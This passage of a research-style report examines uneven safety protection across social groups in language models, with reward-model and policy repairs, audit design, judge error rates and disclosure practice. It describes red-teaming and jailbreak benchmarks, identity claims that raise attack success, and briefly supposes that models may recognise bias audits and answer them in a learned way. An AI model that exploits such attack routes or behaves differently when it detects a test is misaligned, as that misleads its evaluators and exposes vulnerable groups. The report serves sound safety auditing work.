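The correction may also fail to strengthen weak refusals. If the final layer is linear, the correction subtracts an amount proportional to p · h from each score. When p mainly encodes that the prompt mentions a group, p · h may be almost the same for a refusal and a harmful answer, so both scores change by about the same amount and the refusal margin barely changes. A weak margin comes from the combination of a group and a type of answer, so a developer would have to build p from that combination, and nobody has yet shown that this works.

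### Repairing the reward model before the policy

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for cases where the policy gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly, then repairs both models. The search sorts these failures by cause, which determines the repair.

- If only the reward model fails, the example goes into its training data.
- If only the policy fails, the prompt goes into the policy's training.
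- If both fail, the researchers use the example for both.

They first retrain the reward model, then train the policy against it with a variant of GRPO. Both stages also include general helpfulness data and harmless requests that look dangerous, to limit needless refusals.

The order of repairs matters because training against a faulty reward model can undo an earlier repair of the policy. In an invented example, a policy complies with half of the harmful requests about some group, and the reward model gives those requests a refusal margin of −1. A developer first cuts the policy's compliance to 10%, then trains it again against the same reward model. The ideal policy's compliance rises to 23% with β = 1 and to 45% with β = 0.5. If the developer instead raises the margin to 3 before training the original policy, compliance falls to 4.7% with β = 1 and to 0.2% with β = 0.5. Repairing the policy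 alone is safer if it is the last stage of training, but the faulty reward model could still do damage in best-of-n sampling or an output filter.

Liang's team tested the method on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 policy with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The table compares the method with the same two-stage repair using a general safety dataset.

| | Before safety repair | General data, 10,800 pairs | ARES, 4,000 samples |
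|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe responses, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe responses, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 48% | 61% | 56% |

The repaired reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety tests also rose, from 93.2% to 97.6%, and its accuracy on the hardest set of harmful requests rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. On harmless requests, its accuracy at preferring helpful answers fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%.

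Both repairs in the table start with the reward model, so comparing them shows the value of targeted data but does not test whether the reward model should be repaired first. Liang and colleagues argue that it should, but they did not try the reverse order. The closest evidence is a run in which they trained the policy on 3,000 of their prompts with the original reward model. That policy scored 86% on HarmBench, while the full method scored 91% with 2,000 samples. Repairing the reward model probably helped, although the training data also differed.

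The policy improved on its starting score of 75% even with the unrepaired reward model. This conflicts with the researchers' claim that a flawed reward model would keep reinforcing unsafe behaviour. Their original reward model already ranked the better response first in most safety tests, so it could mislead the policy only in cases it judged poorly. A weak margin for one small group could be such a case, and it might barely affect an overall safety score.

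After the repair, a second search found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. But it used the same method as the first, and the researchers say their system does not cover some other kinds of jailbreak. They also graded the policy's answers with the judge that had helped select the failures, so any harm the judge misses would go undetected at both stages. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge on 100 examples.

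When the researchers left out the harmless requests that look dangerous, safety on StrongReject rose from 97% to 99%, but wrongful refusals on XSTest nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%. They did not break down any of these results by social group.

### Repairing only the policy

If the reward model's refusal margins are already even, or the developer no longer uses it, changing the policy directly is simpler. DPO suits this because it can train on pairs in which the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer to the same request. Brito and colleagues used DPO with MiJaBench for a targeted repair and examined how far the added protection carried over to groups and attacks outside the training data.

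That test of transfer matters most because a developer cannot list every group that someone might want to abuse. Even MiJaBench's English prompts left out elderly people. If a model improves only on the groups in its training pairs, it has just learned to protect more named groups. Improvement on other groups would suggest that it recognises abuse more generally, and improvement against new attacks would suggest that it has not just memorised a style of prompt.

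Demir and colleagues instead trained the policy to give similar answers to two requests that differed only in race or gender. This probably slowed the growth of bias without stopping it, because they still used the biased reward model. That model kept giving higher scores to answers that suited the group in the prompt, so the reward and the consistency training pushed the policy in opposite directions.

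Consistency is also a weak safety target on its own. A policy that complies with 40% of harmful requests from every group is consistent, and so is one that refuses everything. Treating people alike may be enough for ordinary requests, but the policy also needs to refuse harmful ones.

The easiest repair is to add an instruction to the prompt, which requires no training. Lee and Seong tried this in 2024 to reduce the identity effect they had found. In Llama 2, the instruction cut the gap in attack success between marginalised and privileged identities from 8.8 percentage points to 2.9. The gap also narrowed in two other models, but partly because attacks succeeded more often when the writer claimed a privileged identity.

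### A smaller gap is not always safer

Those two models became fairer by one measure while giving some users more harmful answers. The table uses invented figures to compare two possible repairs for a model with an uneven attack success rate.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap, in percentage points | Worst group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 20% | 10 | 30% |
| Repair 1 | 29% | 27% | 2 | 29% |
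| Repair 2 | 12% | 4% | 8 | 12% |

The first repair almost closes the gap between the groups, but an attacker who claims to belong to group A still succeeds nearly as often as before, and one who claims to belong to group B succeeds more often. If requests are split equally between the groups, the overall rate of harmful answers rises from 25% to 28%. The second repair leaves most of the gap but cuts the attacker's highest success rate by more than half.

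If the groups describe the speaker, the worst rate is the better measure of security, because an attacker can claim whichever identity works best. If they describe the targets of abuse, the worst rate shows how well the most exposed group is protected. The gap still matters, because a repair that takes group A from 30% to 28% and group B from 20% to 2% would improve the average and the worst rate but leave group A much less protected than group B. The second repair in the table also increases the ratio of group A's rate to group B's from 1.5 to 3. A developer should therefore report the gap, the worst rate and each group's rate before and after the repair.

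Wrongful refusals should be reported alongside these figures, because a model that refuses every request about a group has an attack success rate of zero for that group but is useless to its members.

### Matching the repair to the finding

The right repair depends on where the audit finds the difference. The last column of the table shows how far researchers have tested each repair on group bias.

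| Audit finding | Repair that fits | Evidence on group bias |
|---|---|---|
| All responses to one group's prompts score lower by the same amount | Compare scores only within a prompt when filtering data or outputs; training that does so already needs no repair | Follows from the mathematics |
| An identity statement changes which response ranks first | Add preference pairs with randomly assigned statements | Tested in reward models, but not in policies trained with them |
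| The reward model favours some groups' opinions | FaRM, followed by a check of safety accuracy | Tested in two small reward models |
| The refusal margin is smaller for one group | Retrain the reward model on refusals and harmful answers about that group, then retrain the policy | Untested; REFORM and ARES addressed safety failures in general |
| A simple feature such as length explains the difference | Remove the feature's direction from the finished reward model | Untested |
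| Refusal margins are even, but the policy complies more often for one group | Targeted DPO, with harmless requests included | Tested by target group on MiJaBench |
| The policy answers ordinary requests differently by group | Consistency training, after correcting the reward model if possible | Slowed the growth of race and gender bias with an uncorrected reward model |
| The policy is uneven and the developer cannot retrain it | A defence prompt, with every group's rate checked afterwards | Narrowed gaps by speaker group, sometimes by raising the lower rate |

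## Running an audit that a developer can act on

Before testing, an auditor and a developer should agree on what they will measure and how large a gap would require a fix. Otherwise they may accept the same numbers and still disagree about what to do. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants, citing racial disparities in false positives. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different measure, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk for every group.

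For unsafe output, the agreed limit might be an attack success rate of 5% for any group, or double the rate for requests that name no group. Public opinion can help set priorities. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) uses judgements from 500 paid crowdworkers to help identify which disparities people consider socially significant. But a general sample contains few members of any small group, so auditors should also ask the people the gap affects.

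### Groups and matched prompts

An audit can't reveal weak protection for a group it leaves out. MiJaBench's English prompts, for example, left out elderly people. Auditors should therefore include groups that safety data may neglect, along with majority groups for comparison. Each harmful request needs a matched version for every group and one that names no group, as in a direct probe of a reward model.

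The matching has to hold in every subset of the data that the auditor analyses separately. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models rate job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, then repeated part of the test with reworded instructions. The new wording seemed to put Black applicants 0.32 points behind on a five-point scale. But in that subset, the Black names were on applications that had already scored lower under the original wording. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to about 0.01 points.

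### How many prompts to use

A standard formula gives the approximate number of prompts needed for each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' compliance rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives the usual 5% significance threshold, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

In the earlier two-answer example, a one-point difference in refusal margin produced compliance rates of 4.7% and 11.9%. Telling these rates apart takes about 230 prompts per group. Comparing every pair among 16 groups takes 120 tests. To limit chance findings, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by 120, which raises z₁ to 3.53. The table also shows the numbers for two gaps from earlier studies.

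| Compliance rates | Comparisons | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% and 11.9% | 1 | 230 |
| 4.7% and 11.9% | 16 (each group against the version naming no group) | 420 |
| 4.7% and 11.9% | 120 (every pair among 16 groups) | 560 |
| 46% and 88% (GPT-4o mini on MiJaBench) | 1 | 16 |
| 0.04% and 0.20% (Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen) | 1 | 7,300 |

Auditing ordinary hateful prompts can therefore take hundreds of times as many prompts as auditing jailbreaks. The formula treats the two groups' prompts as unrelated. Matched prompts usually allow a smaller sample, because a model that readily refuses a request for one group tends to refuse it readily for another.

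Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time, so auditors should collect several responses to each one. But extra responses can't replace additional prompts. Suppose an auditor collects ten responses to each of 23 prompts. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 230 responses carry about as much information as 42 independent ones.

An auditor who finds no gap should report the smallest gap the test could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting gaps of known size in their data. They recovered a gap of 0.50 ranking places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller gap included zero. Someone auditing refusals could do the same by relabelling a known share of one group's refusals as harmful answers and checking whether the analysis detects the change.

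### Formats that change the verdict

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how much an audit's format matters. Fourteen models judged requests for financial help, with names signalling each person's race and gender. In one task, the models divided $10,000 among several people. When the requests were identical except for the names, the median model split the money equally every time, and the average gap between White people and other groups was $36. When the people's circumstances also differed, which made the comparison less obvious, the gap was $121.

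The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When the models rated requests one at a time, they favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian people slightly over White people. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian people slightly below White people and showed no clear difference between Black and White people.

Lukk suggests that models may recognise an obvious audit, or may have learned to answer anything that resembles a bias test in a certain way. He also accepts a simpler explanation, that equal shares are the right answer when only the names differ. Vohra and Ravikiran's results fit this explanation. Their models tied the candidates every time when only race varied, but also when only a hobby or neighbourhood did. However, the models usually described the hobby comparison as a bias test too, so these results don't rule out his first suggestion. Some of the increase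 to $121 may also be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance differences raise the average instead of cancelling out.

The reversal between rating and ranking may not extend beyond charity. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for it in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk found for hiring, but their tests of lending and triage were not sensitive enough. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, so part of the original reversal may have come from forcing models to choose an order.

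Both studies concern decisions about people, so their figures do not apply to refusals. But their findings are a good reason to send each group's request in a separate conversation and to phrase it in several ways.

Repeating a test in the same format won't reveal a problem with the format. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models, mostly decision models like Jev that choose from a list of options. On BBQ, swapping two of the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of answers, depending on the model and question category. Rerunning the test with different random seeds changed only 0.52% of answers.

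In another test, the models had to answer whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. One Qwen model almost always answered yes, so it appeared to identify the stereotype nearly every time when the stereotypical sentence came first and almost never when it came second. The average over both orders correctly shows no preference.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also recommend looking at the probabilities behind an answer. Jev declined to choose on 99.5% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, so its answers showed almost no bias, but its probabilities leaned towards stereotypes. When a question asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, Jev gave 64% to the answer that nobody could tell, 36% to the judge and nothing to the cook. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request in a small audit may still be more likely to comply for one group than for another.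 Where a developer provides probabilities, an auditor can compare them directly. Otherwise, the auditor needs many more responses to detect a difference.

### Errors by the judge

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, give an unusually full account of how often an automated judge is wrong. They tested eight models with open weights on 264 harmful requests, as written and with jailbreaks applied. Measured against human labels, their judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

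An auditor can't simply use these rates to correct the benchmark's results. If the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, even a perfectly safe model would appear unsafe 37.9% of the time. The judge flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks, so the labelled responses were probably harder to judge than the rest. The labels are also less certain than they could be, because nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses but a single reviewer labelled the others.

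An audit of group bias needs the judge's error rates for each group, because uneven errors can create a gap in the measured rates even when the chatbot treats the groups the same. In an invented example, a chatbot complies with 10% of harmful requests about each of two groups, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers for both. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the safe responses about one group and 8% of those about the other, the measured compliance rates will be 10.8% and 16.2%.

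### Failures that need no attack

Maple and colleagues sent each model the same requests with and without a jailbreak to separate failures the jailbreak caused from those that already existed. The table shows how often responses were unsafe in four of their eleven categories.

| Category | Without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
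| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

Violent crime and hate have similar failure rates with a jailbreak, but they call for different repairs. Models usually refused plain requests about violent crime, so a developer would need to train them to recognise the same requests in disguise. Most of the failures on hate also occurred with plain requests. The figures for single categories are rough because each is based on only 24 requests. Across eight models, the 1.56% for violent crimes is 3 of 192 responses.

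The benchmark doesn't report results by social group, but the same method would work for comparing groups. If jailbreaks succeed equally often for two groups but plain harmful requests succeed more often for one, the training data probably needs more examples of ordinary refusals for that group.

Three of the five largest models gave fewer unsafe responses when the request included a jailbreak. They may have failed to interpret the disguised requests, or may have refused them because they were disguised. An auditor can check for the second explanation by applying the same jailbreak to harmless requests and seeing whether the model refuses those too.

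### What outsiders can learn

An outsider who can only send prompts to a chatbot can measure unequal protection but usually can't trace it to the reward model. Some comparisons can narrow down the cause. If the gap appears in a company's app but not when developers use the same model directly, the likely cause is a filter or system prompt. If the company has released an open base model from the same family, the gap may already appear there. A system card, the safety report that many developers publish with a new model, would help if it gave refusal rates by group or described tests of the reward model.

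Even testing the chatbot can be difficult. Maple and colleagues left out closed models partly because the terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing, and partly to stop the companies from retaining the test prompts.

A developer could answer the main question without releasing its reward model. It could score the auditor's matched refusals and harmful answers and return the refusal margins for each group. It could also run the auditor's prompts on copies of the chatbot saved before and after it was trained against the reward model. The auditor would have to trust that the developer used the right models, but would learn much more than by testing the chatbot alone.

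### Whether companies act on audits

The best-known evidence that companies respond to published audits comes from face analysis. Gender Shades, a 2018 study, found that commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the systems again. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, did worse, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group.

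Publicity probably contributed, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so their results don't show whether those two companies were also improving. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives another example, in which users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm often favoured white faces, and Twitter then published the algorithm and offered prizes for finding biases in it. Such cases are not representative, because companies that ignore an audit or fix a problem before release attract less attention.

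Newer models don't necessarily correct older biases. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) followed how language models judged venture pitches over 13 months and 248,400 queries. The bias persisted in every model, and the successors of withdrawn models showed it in different forms.

Some developers also have a legal reason to test. The European Union's AI Act requires developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce those risks. Systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights. A severe weakness affecting one group in a widely used chatbot might qualify, but a small gap in reward scores probably would not.

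### Whom to tell first

Publishing a weakness warns the people at risk and puts pressure on the developer, but it can also help attackers. The balance depends on whether the weakness involves the identity a user claims or the group being targeted. If claiming a certain identity made a chatbot much more willing to give dangerous instructions, naming that identity would reveal most of the attack, so the auditor should tell the developer privately and set a date for publication. If the chatbot protects one target group less well, members of that group have good reason to want to know, and the finding gives a harasser little help without the prompts.

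Maple and colleagues set a good example of what to publish. They released each system's overall results but withheld the attack prompts and code, which approved reviewers can examine privately. They also withheld each system's results by type of harm until they could give margins of error. They gave developers 14 days' notice, which is too short for retraining. The Gender Shades team gave companies more time, sending them its paper about seven weeks before the press named them.

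Private reporting has practical problems. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find, and notes that recipients don't pass reports on by default. If several companies use the same flawed preference dataset, the auditor may have to contact each one. Private reporting also protects people less when the model has open weights, because the developer cannot fix copies that others have already downloaded.

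### What to put in the report

A developer needs enough detail to reproduce the problem, choose a fix and check that it worked. The table uses invented results to show what an auditor with access to the reward model might write.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | The chatbot complies more often with requests for abuse about group A than with the same requests naming no group. |
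| Size | It complied with 67 of 560 requests about group A (12.0%) and 26 of 560 naming no group (4.6%). The difference is 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 10.5. |
| Suspected stage | Training against the reward model. The gap was absent beforehand, and the average refusal margin is 2.0 for group A and 3.0 with no group. |
| Proposed repair | Add refusals paired with harmful answers about group A, and harmless requests with helpful answers. Retrain the reward model, then the chatbot. |
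| Retest | Use 560 new requests per version. The repair passes if compliance for group A is below 6% and wrongful refusals rise by no more than 1 percentage point. |

An outsider should write "unknown" for the suspected stage unless other evidence supports a guess. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that developers often have to fix a deployed model too quickly to retrain it fully, so the report should also suggest a temporary measure, such as a defence prompt.

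The report should give the test date and the exact model version. During the study of venture pitches, providers retired two models, removed another, and changed a fourth without renaming it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that follow-up audits have often just repeated a one-time test, and presents a system for auditing OpenAI and DeepSeek models repeatedly. A developer can repeat an audit internally by running the auditor's matched requests on every new version before release. The developer should keep some of those requests out of training, so that a better score doesn't just reflect training on the test.
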